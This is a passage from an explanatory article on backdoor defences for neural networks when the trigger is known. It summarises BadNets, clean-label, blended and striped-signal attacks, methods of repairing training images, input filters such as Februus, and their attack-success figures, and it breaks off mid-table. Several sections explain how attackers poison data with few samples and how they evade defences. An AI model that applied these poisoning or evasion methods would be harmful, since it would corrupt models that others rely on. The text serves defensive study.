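# Defending neural networks against backdoors when the trigger is known

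## What a backdoor trigger is and what it means to know it

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that an attacker has trained into the model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign, a faint pattern laid over a photograph, or an odd word in a sentence. Without it, the model works as its users expect. The first demonstrations date from 2017, and much of the research on defence since then has tried to detect whether a model has a backdoor and what triggers it. A defender who already knows the trigger has a narrower problem. They can remove it from the training data, remove it from inputs before the model processes them, or change the model so that it no longer responds to the trigger.

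### How poisoned samples plant a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) put a backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier, using a dataset of 8,612 images of American road signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied some of the training images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, and labelled the stamped stop signs as speed limits. The yellow square is the trigger, and each stamped image is a poisoned sample, meaning a training example to which the attacker has added the trigger. "Speed limit" is the target class, the label the attacker wants triggered inputs to receive.

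Training then runs as usual, adjusting the weights to reduce the total error over clean and poisoned samples together. Only the square distinguishes the stamped stop signs from the others, so the network has to use it to fit both sets of labels. In Gu and colleagues' test, the trained model classified 90.3% of stamped stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

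Testing on clean data does not reveal the backdoor. The backdoored model averaged 89.3% accuracy on unstamped signs, against 90.0% for an honestly trained one, and a customer who checks the model on held-out photographs would accept either. A bigger test set would not help, because none of its images would contain the square. Accuracy changed more for individual types of sign, falling from 88.3% to 82.9% on speed limits and rising from 91.0% to 93.3% on warnings, but a customer could not see these changes without an honestly trained model for comparison.

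The attacker may need very few poisoned samples. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added around 50 to a face-recognition training set of about 600,000 images, and the trained model then classified more than 90% of their triggered test images as the person they had chosen.

Someone who looks through the data may notice a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. A clean-label attack avoids this by leaving the labels of the poisoned samples correct. The attacker would stamp the square only on pictures of real speed limits. The network would learn to treat the square as further evidence for that class, and would later classify a stop sign bearing the square as a speed limit. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, showed that this can work, but nothing in the data forces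 the network to rely on the trigger, since the speed limits are recognisable without it. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the attack weakened rapidly once they poisoned less than a fifth of the target class, whereas they cite 1–4% of corrupted samples as enough when the attacker can falsify labels.

### The trigger as a function

It helps to think of a trigger as a function $T$ that takes an ordinary input $x$ and returns a triggered one, such as the same image with the yellow square added. Chen and colleagues define it as a "pattern-injection function" of a pattern and an input. Three versions of $T$ cover most image attacks with a fixed trigger, meaning the same pattern on every input.

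A patch replaces pixels. Let $v$ be the pattern and $m$ a mask that equals 1 at the pixels the patch covers and 0 elsewhere:

$$T(x) = m \odot v + (1-m) \odot x$$

The sign $\odot$ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel, so the pattern shows where the mask is 1 and the original picture everywhere else.

A blended image mixes the pattern into the whole picture at a ratio $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

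$$T(x) = \alpha v + (1-\alpha)\,x$$

Chen and colleagues blended a Hello Kitty cartoon into faces this way. The blend ratio $\alpha$ can differ between training and use. A low $\alpha$ during training makes the poisoned samples hard to notice, and a higher $\alpha$ during use makes the attack succeed more often.

An added signal is simply a sum, $T(x) = x + v$. For traffic signs Barni and colleagues used a sine wave running across the image,

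$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin(2\pi j f / w),$$

where $j$ is the pixel's column, $w$ the width of the image, $f$ the number of waves and $\Delta$ their strength. With $\Delta = 20$ and $f = 6$ the result is six vertical stripes, faint enough that the authors call them almost invisible.

How much of the original image a defender who knows the trigger can recover depends on how the trigger was applied. If the attacker added a signal $v$, subtracting it restores the original, except at pixels where the sum went past the darkest or brightest permitted value. A blend can also be reversed, up to rounding, if the defender knows $\alpha$ as well as the pattern: $x = (T(x) - \alpha v)/(1-\alpha)$. A patch can't be reversed, because the pixels under the mask contain no trace of $x$, and even a defender who knows the patch exactly can only guess what it covered.

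The same notation applies to text. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) uses $x \oplus t$ for a sentence $x$ into which the attacker has inserted a trigger $t$, such as the meaningless token "cf" at the end of a film review. With a varying trigger, the attacker follows one procedure throughout, but what it adds differs from input to input. In *Reflection Backdoor* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020), for example, the attacker lays a randomly chosen reflection over each image.

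### Measuring the attack, and why zero is the wrong baseline

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that get the attacker's chosen output. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, compute it on every class except the target class $t$. Writing $F$ for the classifier and $y$ for the true label,

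$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{(x,y) : y \neq t,\; F(T(x)) = t\}}{\#\{(x,y) : y \neq t\}}$$

A defence aims to bring the attack success rate close to zero while leaving clean accuracy about where it was. This rate counts only errors that produce the attacker's target label. If the model classifies a stop sign stamped with the trigger as a warning sign, but the attacker wanted a different label, the attack counts as a failure even though the model is wrong.

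A harmless model usually has an ASR above zero. Suppose there are 13 classes with equally many test images each (Liu and colleagues used a 13-class subset of a German traffic-sign dataset). If the trigger spoils the picture so badly that the model is in effect guessing, one answer in 13 will be the target class, which gives an ASR of 7.7%. A flawless classifier would also score 7.7% under Liu and colleagues' definition, because they count test samples without excluding the target class's own images, which the classifier correctly recognises.

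The ASR can fall below that 8% or so, though. Liu and colleagues' clean model got 12.6% of the German sign images wrong. If a classifier with that error rate spread its errors evenly over the 12 wrong labels, its ASR on images from outside the target class would be about 1%. On a Belgian dataset with 11 classes, where guessing would give 9.1%, Liu and colleagues measured 0.75% after one of their clean-ups.

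A trigger can cause errors even in a network with no backdoor. A square on a sign hides part of it, and when Gu and colleagues ran their honestly trained network on stamped signs, average accuracy dropped from 90.0% to 82.0%, with the largest drop on speed limits (88.3% to 72.6%). Such errors are not spread evenly across classes, and some will fall on whichever class an attacker might have picked. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) repeats an earlier observation that backdoored networks also tend to favour the target label in their ordinary mistakes. So a defended model with an ASR of 5% or 10% may or may not still have a working backdoor. An ASR this low is hard to interpret unless the paper also reports the ASR of an honestly trained model on the same triggered images.

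### What a defender may know

At most, a defender knows the exact pattern, which here means the yellow square, its size and its place on the sign. If the attacker has falsified labels, inspecting the training data is a good way to find the pattern, because the mislabelled images stand out and the square becomes obvious when several of them are viewed side by side. A clean-label attack leaves no mislabelled images to notice. In experiments, the researchers testing the defence normally know the pattern because they planted the backdoor themselves.

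For triggers with no pattern to write down, knowing the trigger means knowing the procedure that produces it. Guo and colleagues describe an attack that bends each image very slightly according to a fixed warping field. A defender who has the warping field can apply it to any image and so make unlimited triggered examples. A defender might have the procedure because the attack follows a published method, or because the attacker's code has come to light. The procedure is less useful when the trigger varies, because someone who knows how to generate reflections still does not know which reflection lies over a given image.

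A defender may also have only examples of the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues, 2025) uses "trigger-known" for this setting, in which someone has identified an attack and the defender has a small set of inputs containing the true trigger (2,000 images in the paper's tests on image classifiers). Such a set can come from detectors that flag suspicious training samples or suspicious inputs to the deployed model. The defender can train on these examples, but can add the trigger to new images only if the pattern is simple enough to extract.

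All three count as a known trigger because what the defender has comes from the attacker's own trigger. A recovered trigger, by contrast, is an approximation that the defender computes from the model. Neural Cleanse, a defence from 2019, looks for a small patch that pushes clean inputs into a given class. It repeats the search for other classes and treats an abnormally small patch as the likely trigger.

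The recovered trigger may not match the attacker's. *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* notes that poisoning with one pattern leaves a model with several valid triggers, so the search can find a different one. The search can also fail to find a working trigger. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) ran Neural Cleanse on an image model whose backdoor activates only when several patterns occur together. With the search restricted to small patches, the triggers it recovered did not activate the backdoor, and it identified the wrong target class. Chapagain and colleagues assume that the defender has poisoned samples, and proceed the same way whether these come from a known trigger or a reconstructed one.

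### Where the defender can act

Guo and colleagues sort defences by whether they operate on the training data, the inputs in use, or the model. For the yellow square, a defender working on the training data finds the stamped images, discards them or paints over the square, and retrains the model. A defender working on the inputs uses software to cover the square in each camera frame before the frame reaches the classifier. Both are forms of trigger removal, which takes the trigger out of data or inputs without directly editing the weights. Unlearning operates on the model, changing its trained weights until it stops responding to the square.

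The choice of defense depends partly on who the defender is. Only the party that trains the model can clean the training data, so a customer who bought a finished model is left with filtering inputs or unlearning the backdoor. Retraining a large model may be impractical. Filtering has to run as fast as the system it protects, which matters in a moving car, and it leaves the backdoor in the weights, where any triggered input the filter misses can still activate it. Unlearning tries to remove the backdoor but can damage whatever else those weights do.

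Two unlearning methods are common in the literature. Relabelled fine-tuning trains the model further on triggered inputs with their correct labels, so that it again classifies a stop sign with a yellow square as a stop sign. Gradient ascent raises the model's loss on triggered inputs paired with the attacker's label, usually alongside ordinary training on clean inputs to preserve its other behaviour.

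### Why study the favourable case

Most defenders will not have the trigger, though some obtain it after an incident or an audit. Testing a defence with the true trigger is useful more generally because it bounds how well the defence can be expected to work without it. A defender who must first find the trigger will end up with an approximation at best, and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review of the early literature, reports that removal becomes markedly less effective when the recovered trigger is inconsistent with the original. If a method cannot remove a backdoor using the true trigger, there is little reason to expect it to succeed with an approximation. Success with the true trigger is weaker evidence, because it does not show whether a defender could find the trigger.

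Neutralising the known trigger may leave the backdoor in place, contrary to the assumption so far. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) find in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* that patterns quite unlike the attacker's can activate the same backdoor. If they are right, the known-trigger case shows only the most a defender can do about that one trigger.

Liu and colleagues call the setting "white-box trigger removal". Here, "white-box" means that the defender has identified the trigger pattern, and their defender edits the poisoned images. The name can mislead, because a white-box defence ordinarily has access to the model's weights and internal activations.

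## Cleaning fixed triggers out of training images

Liu and colleagues tested white-box trigger removal in 2020 as a side experiment in a paper on a new attack that uses reflections as the trigger. They wanted to show that their attack would survive defences that defeat older ones. For comparison, they planted three older backdoors, removed each trigger from the poisoned training images, retrained the network and measured how often the attack still worked. They had an interest in seeing the older attacks fail, and they report the test in only one paragraph, a small table and part of an appendix. The test is still a useful place to start because the three triggers need quite different repairs.

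### The design of the experiment

The experiment used five sets of images: German traffic signs (the GTSRB dataset), Belgian signs, Chinese signs, the faces of 60 public figures (PubFig), and a 12-class sample of ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The training sets are small, ranging from 2,028 images for the Chinese signs to 12,406 for the ImageNet sample. Liu and colleagues used ResNet-34, a standard image classifier with 34 layers, and repeated the test on the ImageNet sample with DenseNet, which has more connections between layers.

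In each dataset they took the first class as the target class and added the trigger to 20% of its training images. These poisoned images made up 0.57% to 3.27% of the whole training set, or about 150 images for the German signs. They trained the network for 200 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded the ASR on triggered test images. Then they removed the trigger from the poisoned training images and trained again under the same conditions. The ASR after removal therefore measures how often the trigger works on a network trained with the repaired images.

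A repair to training data has to break the association between the trigger and the target class while leaving an image from which the network can still learn something. It doesn't have to recover the original picture, so the standard is lower than a defender would want for an image that a deployed model is about to classify.

### Filling in a patch

The BadNets trigger in this experiment was a small block of black and white squares in the bottom right corner. Liu and colleagues replaced it with the mean pixel value of the three adjacent patches of the same size, which are to the left, above and on the diagonal. If those patches have average brightnesses of 90, 100 and 140, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the whole corner block becomes grey with a value of 110.

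The part of the image under the squares is lost, but the corner of a traffic-sign photograph rarely shows which sign it is. Filling in the corner can also create a new problem. If the defender does this only on poisoned images, and all of them belong to the target class, a flat grey corner becomes predictive of that class. This probably does little harm, since the attacker's test images have black and white squares in the corner, not a grey block. A cautious defender could avoid the problem by filling in the same corner on every training image.

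The repair also doesn't correct false labels. If the attacker stamped the trigger on an image of a stop sign and labelled it "speed limit", filling in the stamp leaves an ordinary stop sign with the wrong label. The defender still has to correct the label or discard the image.

### Denoising a clean-label attack

The second attack, which Liu and colleagues call CL, comes from *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019). It also uses black and white squares in the corner, but the labels of the poisoned images stay correct. With only that change, the attack mostly fails, because the network can recognise the pictures without the squares. Turner and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. Even when they stamped the squares on a quarter of the target class's pictures, the ASR passed 50% for only one of the ten possible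 target classes.

Their remedy was to make the poisoned images hard to recognise. Before adding the squares, the attacker changes each picture slightly so that a separate, already trained classifier gets it wrong:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y)$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $y$ is its correct label and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of that separate classifier, which is high when the classifier is wrong. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small enough that a person still sees the same object. In Liu and colleagues' version, no pixel moved by more than 16 levels out of 255. The change, known as an adversarial perturbation, is different for every image. The attacker needs it only during training, because the squares alone are enough to trigger the backdoor at test time.

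With the perturbation, 75 poisoned images (1.5% of the target class) gave an ASR above 50% for half of the classes. Turner and colleagues also tracked the network's loss on the poisoned images during training. The loss was low on images with the squares but stayed high until the end of training on the same images without them. The network had learned to classify these images by their squares rather than their content.

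To clean the images, Liu and colleagues used non-local means, a standard method for removing noise from photographs. It replaces each pixel with an average of other pixels in the image, and the weight of each depends on how similar its surroundings are:

$$\hat{x}(p) = \frac{1}{C(p)} \sum_q w(p,q)\, x(q), \qquad w(p,q) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|N(p)-N(q)\|^2}{h^2}\right)$$

In this common form of the method, $N(p)$ is the small block of pixels around $p$, $h$ sets the strength of the filter, and $C(p)$ is the sum of the weights, so the result is a weighted average. Suppose $p$ lies in a patch of blue sky. Another patch of sky might differ from it by a squared distance of $0.5h^2$ and get a weight of $e^{-0.5}$, or about 0.61. A patch across the edge of a sign, at a squared distance of $9h^2$, gets a weight of about 0.0001 and has almost no effect. The filter therefore smooths the sky without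 blurring the sign into it.

An adversarial perturbation that raises some sky pixels by 16 levels and lowers others by 16 will partly cancel when the filter averages pixels from similar blocks. But the trigger's squares have high contrast and resemble nothing else in the picture, so the filter finds few similar blocks for a pixel inside them and leaves its value roughly unchanged. If the filter worked as designed, it weakened the perturbation but left much of the actual trigger in place.

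Removing the perturbation could still defeat the attack, because it makes the pictures easy to recognise and returns the attack to the weak version that Turner and colleagues started from. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) fits this account, since its clean-label attacks without the perturbation needed more poisoned samples to produce an effective backdoor. However, Liu and colleagues did not test the two parts separately, so this explanation is an inference. They also do not report the strength of the filter. A weak filter leaves the perturbation, while a very strong one blurs the picture until it is hard to recognise again, which gives the network a new reason to rely on the squares. Turner and colleagues suspect that blurry training images still produce only a weak backdoor, because the network learns to use the trigger when little else is visible, but not when a clear object is also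 present.

Denoising also doesn't use any knowledge of the trigger. A defender who knew the squares could have filled them in, as with BadNets, and then denoised the rest of the image.

### Subtracting stripes and reversing blends

The third attack, SIG, adds the striped signal $v$ of Barni and colleagues, with the same strength of 20 and six waves across the image. Liu and colleagues subtracted $v$ from each poisoned image to remove the stripes.

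At the crest of a wave $v$ is 20. A pixel of 100 becomes 120 in the poisoned image, and subtraction returns it to 100. A pixel of 250 would become 270, but an ordinary image file cannot hold a value above 255, so it is clipped to 255. Subtracting 20 then gives 235, which is 15 levels too dark. Dark pixels are clipped too. In the trough of a wave, where $v$ is −20, a pixel of 10 is clipped to 0, and subtracting $v$ gives 20, which is 10 levels too bright.

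These errors never exceed 20 levels and occur only in pixels that began above 235 or below 20, but they follow the trigger's pattern. In an overexposed sky where every pixel is 255, the crests of the trigger leave the pixels at 255, and subtracting the trigger lowers them to 235. The troughs lower the pixels to 235, and subtracting the trigger restores them to 255. The repaired sky has six faint dark bands where the crests were. A picture with large white areas can therefore keep half of the attacker's pattern at its original spacing.

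The defender must also know where the stripes fall on the image. The traffic sign images are 224 columns wide, and each wave spans about 37 columns. If cropping has shifted the stripes by half a wave, or about 19 columns, subtracting the original pattern doubles their strength from 20 to 40. A wrong estimate of the strength is less serious, since subtracting stripes of strength 15 from stripes of strength 20 leaves stripes of strength 5.

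Liu and colleagues did not test removal on a blended trigger, but the arithmetic is similar and in one respect kinder to the defender. Take a blend with $\alpha = 0.2$, in which the pattern has a value of 200 at some pixel and the original picture 100. The poisoned pixel is $0.2 \times 200 + 0.8 \times 100 = 120$, and the inversion gives

$$\frac{120 - 0.2 \times 200}{1 - 0.2} = 100.$$

A blended value always lies between the two values being blended, so clipping never occurs. The only unavoidable error comes from rounding, and dividing by $1 - \alpha$ magnifies it. An error of half a level grows to about 0.6 at $\alpha = 0.2$ and to 5 at $\alpha = 0.9$. At $\alpha = 1$ the pattern hides the picture completely and the formula divides by zero, so the pixels can't be recovered, as with a patch. A wrong $\alpha$ also causes errors. A defender who assumed 0.15 in this example would get about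 106 instead of 100.

### What happened to the attack success rate

The table gives Liu and colleagues' figures for the ASR before and after removal, in per cent. The column for guessing is one divided by the number of classes.

| Dataset | Guessing | BadNets, filled in | CL, denoised | SIG, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs (GTSRB) | 7.7 | 24.12 → 15.38 | 78.03 → 18.18 | 73.26 → 17.29 |
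| Belgian signs | 9.1 | 11.40 → 0.75 | 46.25 → 8.33 | 51.86 → 0.88 |
| Chinese signs | 4.5 | 25.24 → 7.23 | 63.63 → 11.52 | 57.39 → 6.10 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 1.7 | 42.86 → 13.33 | 78.67 → 31.74 | 69.01 → 8.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-34 | 8.3 | 15.77 → 8.98 | 55.38 → 17.69 | 63.84 → 8.45 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 8.3 | 20.14 → 7.32 | 67.43 → 12.93 | 68.00 → 7.37 |

Every figure falls. Subtraction does best, as expected of a repair that recovers most pixels exactly, and leaves at most 8.45% on every dataset except the German signs. Denoising leaves more than subtraction on every dataset.

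All three repairs may have worked almost perfectly on the German signs, which look like an exception because the ASR was still 15% to 18% after each repair. The poisoned images made up 3.16% of the German training set and a fifth of the target class, so the target class made up about 16% of the set. Liu and colleagues' ASR also counts test images of the target class, so if the test set had the same mix, a network with no backdoor and no errors would score about 16%. This would also explain why filling in the patch, denoising the image and subtracting the trigger almost exactly all left about the same ASR.

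The Belgian figures do not fit this explanation. By the same calculation, the target class made up about 12% of the training images, yet the ASR after removal was below 1% for two of the attacks. Either the Belgian test set contained very few images of that class, or the authors left them out of the count. The paper does not give the ASR of a network trained on clean data from the start, which would have resolved this. It also does not give clean accuracy after removal for these three attacks, so the effect of the repairs on clean accuracy is unknown. Each result is a single figure, with no indication of how much it would vary between training runs.

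On faces, the CL attack still had an ASR of 31.74% after denoising. With 60 people to choose from, that is far above what guessing or the mix of classes would produce, so part of the backdoor almost certainly survived. This attack had also hurt the network in a way that the others had not: clean accuracy on faces was 78.50% with the CL backdoor, against 91.31% for a network trained on clean data. Perhaps the perturbation changed the faces in ways that the filter preserved as it would real detail. Turner and colleagues prefer perturbations that add visible features of another class, which an averaging filter would not remove the way it removes fine grain.

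A modest ASR after removal may also understate the danger, because the attacker can strengthen the trigger at test time. When Barni and colleagues chose a danger sign as the target, strengthening the stripes on the test images raised the average ASR from 26% to 78% across the seven signs that were easiest to attack. Turner and colleagues trained networks on a faint version of their corner pattern. Wherever the faint pattern had an ASR above 20%, the full-strength pattern raised it to essentially 100%. Liu and colleagues do not report testing their cleaned networks against a stronger trigger.

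### Whether a fixed pattern explains the result

Liu and colleagues conclude that removal defeats the three older attacks so easily because those attacks "rely on fixed backdoor patterns". By contrast, their own attack uses reflections that vary from image to image, and it kept an ASR of 85.01% on the German signs after attempted removal. The explanation is plausible, but only one of the three older attacks provides much evidence for it.

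The BadNets results provide almost no evidence for the cleaning method, because the backdoor barely worked before cleaning. Its attack success rate was 24.12% on the German signs, compared with more than 90% in the original experiment by Gu and colleagues, and 11.40% on the Belgian signs, which is close to chance. The attack was probably weak because nobody changed the labels. Liu and colleagues describe BadNets as an attack that changes labels, but they also write that they poisoned images from the target class, which would already have the label the attacker wanted. They do not state which they did for BadNets. When Turner and colleagues changed the labels, they needed only about 75 poisoned images for a very effective attack on CIFAR-10, so 150 stamped and mislabelled traffic signs should have worked well.

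Random cropping can't explain why BadNets failed. Liu and colleagues did train with random crops and rotations, and Turner and colleagues found that random crops and flips make a pattern in a single corner essentially useless. But the CL attack reached 78.03% with the same kind of squares in the same corner and the same kind of training. Unlike BadNets, CL also perturbed the images, which is necessary only when the labels are correct.

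CL does not fit the explanation either. Its squares are fixed, but its perturbation is computed separately for each image, and the defender did not know it. Denoising still removed most of the attack's effect. So a defender can remove a component that varies between images without knowing its exact form, provided it looks like noise and the picture doesn't.

Defences that use no knowledge of the trigger also weakened the CL and SIG backdoors, which is another reason for caution. In the same paper, Liu and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the backdoored network on held-out clean images of German signs. The ASR of CL fell from 78.3% to 20% after one epoch, and that of SIG from 73.0% to 25% after four. Retraining the whole network with knowledge of the trigger lowered these figures to 18.18% and 17.29%. On this dataset, the extra knowledge therefore gained the defender at most about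 2 points against CL and 8 against SIG. Both backdoors were so fragile that nearly any disturbance to the network would have damaged them.

SIG adds the same stripes to every poisoned image. Because the defender knows the stripes, they can subtract them, which lowers the attack success rate (ASR) to about chance on ImageNet with both networks. Subtraction works here because the stripes are added to the image. It cannot undo a patch, which is also fixed but replaces the pixels it covers.

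Fixed patterns have become more effective attacks since 2020. *Checkerboard* (2026) argues that many earlier ones were weak because of their design, since a fixed trigger in correctly labeled images has to shift the network's internal features strongly and consistently enough to compete with the images' real content. It derives a pattern from a formula, without training a model or looking at the data, and reports that this pattern outperforms earlier clean-label attacks that limit how much the image changes. Better patterns of this kind would probably survive the casual retraining that defeated CL and SIG. If the attacker simply adds the pattern to the image, though, subtracting it should work just as well as before, because subtraction does not depend on how easily a network learns the pattern.

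### Why not delete the poisoned images?

Repairing poisoned images may seem pointless, because a defender who can identify them could delete them instead. Deletion would also avoid the dark bands and grey corners that repair can leave. Liu and colleagues do not compare the two approaches.

When the attacker has falsified the labels, deletion is usually the better choice, because a cleaned image would still have the wrong label. Mislabelled images are also comparatively easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to rank a training set of 50,000 that contained 100 mislabelled poisoned images. Among the 300 images that fitted their labels worst, about 20 were poisoned. Searching the training set for the squares in those 20 will then find the others.

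Clean-label images are still useful training data, so a defender may want to keep them. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, deleting them would have removed a fifth of the target class and nothing from the other classes. For the Chinese signs, that is about 18 of roughly 90 images. Barni and colleagues poisoned up to 40% of a class of handwritten digits, and deleting that many could make the network noticeably worse at recognising the digit.

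The strength of this reply depends on how much data the attacker has to poison, and newer attacks need much less. *Narcissus* (2022) describes a clean-label attack that works by poisoning 0.5% of the target class, or 0.05% of the training set. In a class of 5,000 images, that is 25 images, and few defenders would bother to restore them.

Repair is easier to justify when the defender knows the trigger but cannot tell which images contain it. The defender can denoise every training image, which loses some sharpness, or fill in the same corner of every image. Subtracting a striped trigger from every image doesn't work, because images that never had the stripes would gain them, shifted by half a wave. Only the poisoned images would then lack stripes, so the absence of stripes would indicate the target class. The defender therefore has to identify the poisoned images before subtracting, for instance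 by measuring how closely each image's brightness follows the known wave, and could then delete them instead.

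## Covering or repainting a patch when the model is already in use

The repairs described so far happen before training. A user who outsources training, as in one scenario Guo and colleagues describe, can act only when the model is in use and must clean each input as it arrives.

This is harder than repairing training data, because the network no longer adapts and has to recognise whatever picture the repair leaves.

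### Finding, cutting out and repainting

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) describes a filter that cleans every image before the classifier receives it. The filter assumes no knowledge of the trigger, so it first has to find the trigger in the image. To do this, it relies on the backdoor's strength. If a sticker alone can make the network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the sticker must dominate the network's decision.

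To locate the sticker, Februus uses GradCAM, a technique that draws a heat map of the image regions behind a prediction. The network's last convolutional layer produces grids $A_i$, called feature maps, which record where in the picture each learned feature appears. GradCAM measures how strongly the score $s_c$ of the predicted class $c$ depends on each feature map, and adds the maps together with those weights:

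$$w_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k,l}\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A_i^{kl}}, \qquad H = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i w_i A_i\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of grid positions, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Suppose the network predicts "speed limit" for a stop sign with a flower sticker. A map that responds to petals might have a weight of 2 and a value of 3 at the sticker, which gives a heat of 6. A map that responds to the octagonal edge lowers the "speed limit" score, so its weight is negative and the heat at the edge is zero.

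Februus replaces the hottest area with a box of neutral colour. Doan and colleagues set the size of the removed area once for each dataset, choosing the largest that lowers accuracy on held-out images by less than 2%. A generative adversarial network then repaints the hole. Its generator fills the hole, while two discriminators learn to tell filled images from real ones, one examining the whole image and the other only the filled area. Training the network requires clean images with holes cut at random, but no labels.

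A defender who knows the patch and its position can cut it out without using a heat map to find it. If the position varies between images, they can search each image for the known pattern, although a sticker photographed at an angle or in shadow will be harder to match.

Doan and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs (all 43 classes this time), Belgian traffic signs and the faces of 170 people from VGGFace2. The triggers were a flower sticker, a Post-it note and, for faces, a tattoo or a flag badge. The researchers poisoned 10% of the training data with mislabelled images, and every backdoor worked on every triggered test image. The figures are percentages.

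| Dataset | ASR | Accuracy on clean inputs | Accuracy on triggered inputs, after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 → 0.25 | 90.79 → 90.18 | 90.08 |
| German signs | 100 → 0.00 | 96.78 → 95.13 | 96.64 |
| Belgian signs | 100 → 0.12 | 97.04 → 95.60 | 96.98 |
| Faces | 100 → 0.00 | 91.86 → 91.79 | 91.78 |

The last column matters most because it gives the share of triggered images that the network classifies correctly after Februus repaints them. In every row, this share is within one percentage point of the network's normal accuracy.

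On both sets of traffic signs, the filter did more harm to clean images than to triggered ones. The heat map marks part of every image. On a triggered sign it marks the sticker, but on a clean sign it probably marks whatever identifies the sign, which the generator then has to make up. A defender who knows the patch can check for it and filter only the images that contain it.

### Why a plain fill can spoil the prediction

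Doan and colleagues report that accuracy drops by as much as 10% without the repainting step. Covering the trigger with a box should stop the backdoor from firing, but the box hides the same part of the object that the patch hid. The box is also a flat, sharp-edged rectangle unlike anything in the training images, and the network's response to those edges affects its prediction. The ASR doesn't measure most of this damage, because it counts only errors towards the target class.

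Repainting has limits too, since the generator's reconstruction of what the patch covered is only a guess. On the German signs, accuracy started to fall once the Post-it note covered more than 14% of the image. When the note covered a quarter, accuracy was down to 80.61%, though the ASR was still only 1.93%. What the patch overlaps presumably matters as much as its size. The flower on the Belgian signs sat in the middle of the sign but took up just 2% of the picture. A patch over the digits of a speed limit would be riskier, because the generator could paint a convincing but wrong number.

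The heat map is the weaker part of the method against more elaborate attacks. Doan and colleagues built a backdoor that the trigger activates only for 50 chosen people out of the 170. Februus lowered its ASR from 97.95% to 15.24%, with 83.61% accuracy on the cleaned images. Such a network has to use the face as well as the trigger, which may spread the heat over both. They also tried training a network to keep its heat map away from the trigger. With a strong penalty, this weakened the backdoor and pushed the network's average confidence below 20%, which a user might notice. Neither attack should matter much to a defender who already knows where the patch is.

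### Moving the patch instead

Moving a patch can make it much less effective. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, planted a backdoor in CIFAR-10 classifiers with a 3 × 3 square in the bottom right corner. When they shifted the square by two or three pixels on the test images, the attack success rate fell from 100% to below 50%. They had added the square after the usual random cropping, so it always covered the same pixels in training, and the network was never trained to respond to it elsewhere.

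A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still move it by moving the whole image. Li and colleagues tried a left-right flip and ShrinkPad, which shrinks a 32-pixel image to 28 pixels and places it at a random position inside a black border. On a ResNet-34, flipping cut the ASR of the square from 100% to 0.8% and clean accuracy from 94.1% to 93.6%. ShrinkPad cut them to 1.5% and 91.4%. Flipping failed against a clean-label attack with a symmetrical pattern, as a defender who had seen the pattern would have expected. The ASR was 98.7% before and 98.8% after.

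An attacker can get past these defences by randomly flipping and shrinking the poisoned images during training, so that the square appears in many positions and sizes. When Li and colleagues did this, the ASR was 100% with no defence, with flipping and with ShrinkPad. The backdoor also worked on printed pictures photographed from different distances, whereas the ordinary backdoor did not. *BATT* (2022) uses a spatial transformation of the image as the trigger instead of a patch.

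ShrinkPad has done worse in later tests, even without such an attacker. Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026), in *SemPurify*, found that it cut clean accuracy on German traffic signs from 98.31% to 41.84%, perhaps because the network had not learned to handle shrunken images with black borders. Covering a known patch avoids both problems, since it leaves the rest of the image in place and works however the attacker trained the network.

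### Purifying the whole image with a diffusion model

Recent work relies more on diffusion models, image generators that turn noise into pictures step by step. A typical purifier blurs the input or adds noise to destroy the trigger, then uses the diffusion model to restore a natural-looking picture. It doesn't require the trigger's position, so in principle it can also remove triggers that cover the whole image.

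Yu and colleagues tested patches and image-wide triggers side by side. Their method, SemPurify, extracts a description of the image, partly as tags such as "church" and "tower" and partly as numerical features. It then blurs the image and has Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, restore it, guided by the description. They compared SemPurify with three other diffusion purifiers, ZIP, DataElixir and SampDetox, and with BDMAE, a local method from *Mask and Restore* (Sun, Pang and colleagues, 2023). BDMAE repeatedly hides three quarters of the image and has another network fill the gaps. It repaints areas where the filling looks unlike the original or changes the predicted label, so it needs only the classifier's predictions, whereas Februus needs the classifier's internal activations.

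The table shows their results on German traffic signs. Each of the three trigger columns gives the ASR and then the accuracy on triggered images after cleaning, in per cent. The blend trigger is a Hello Kitty picture mixed into the image at a ratio of 0.1, and the warp trigger bends the image slightly. Clean accuracy is for the network with the patch backdoor.

| Defence | Patch | Blend | Warp | Clean accuracy |
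|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.00 / 5.70 | 98.95 / 6.68 | 99.93 / 5.76 | 98.31 |
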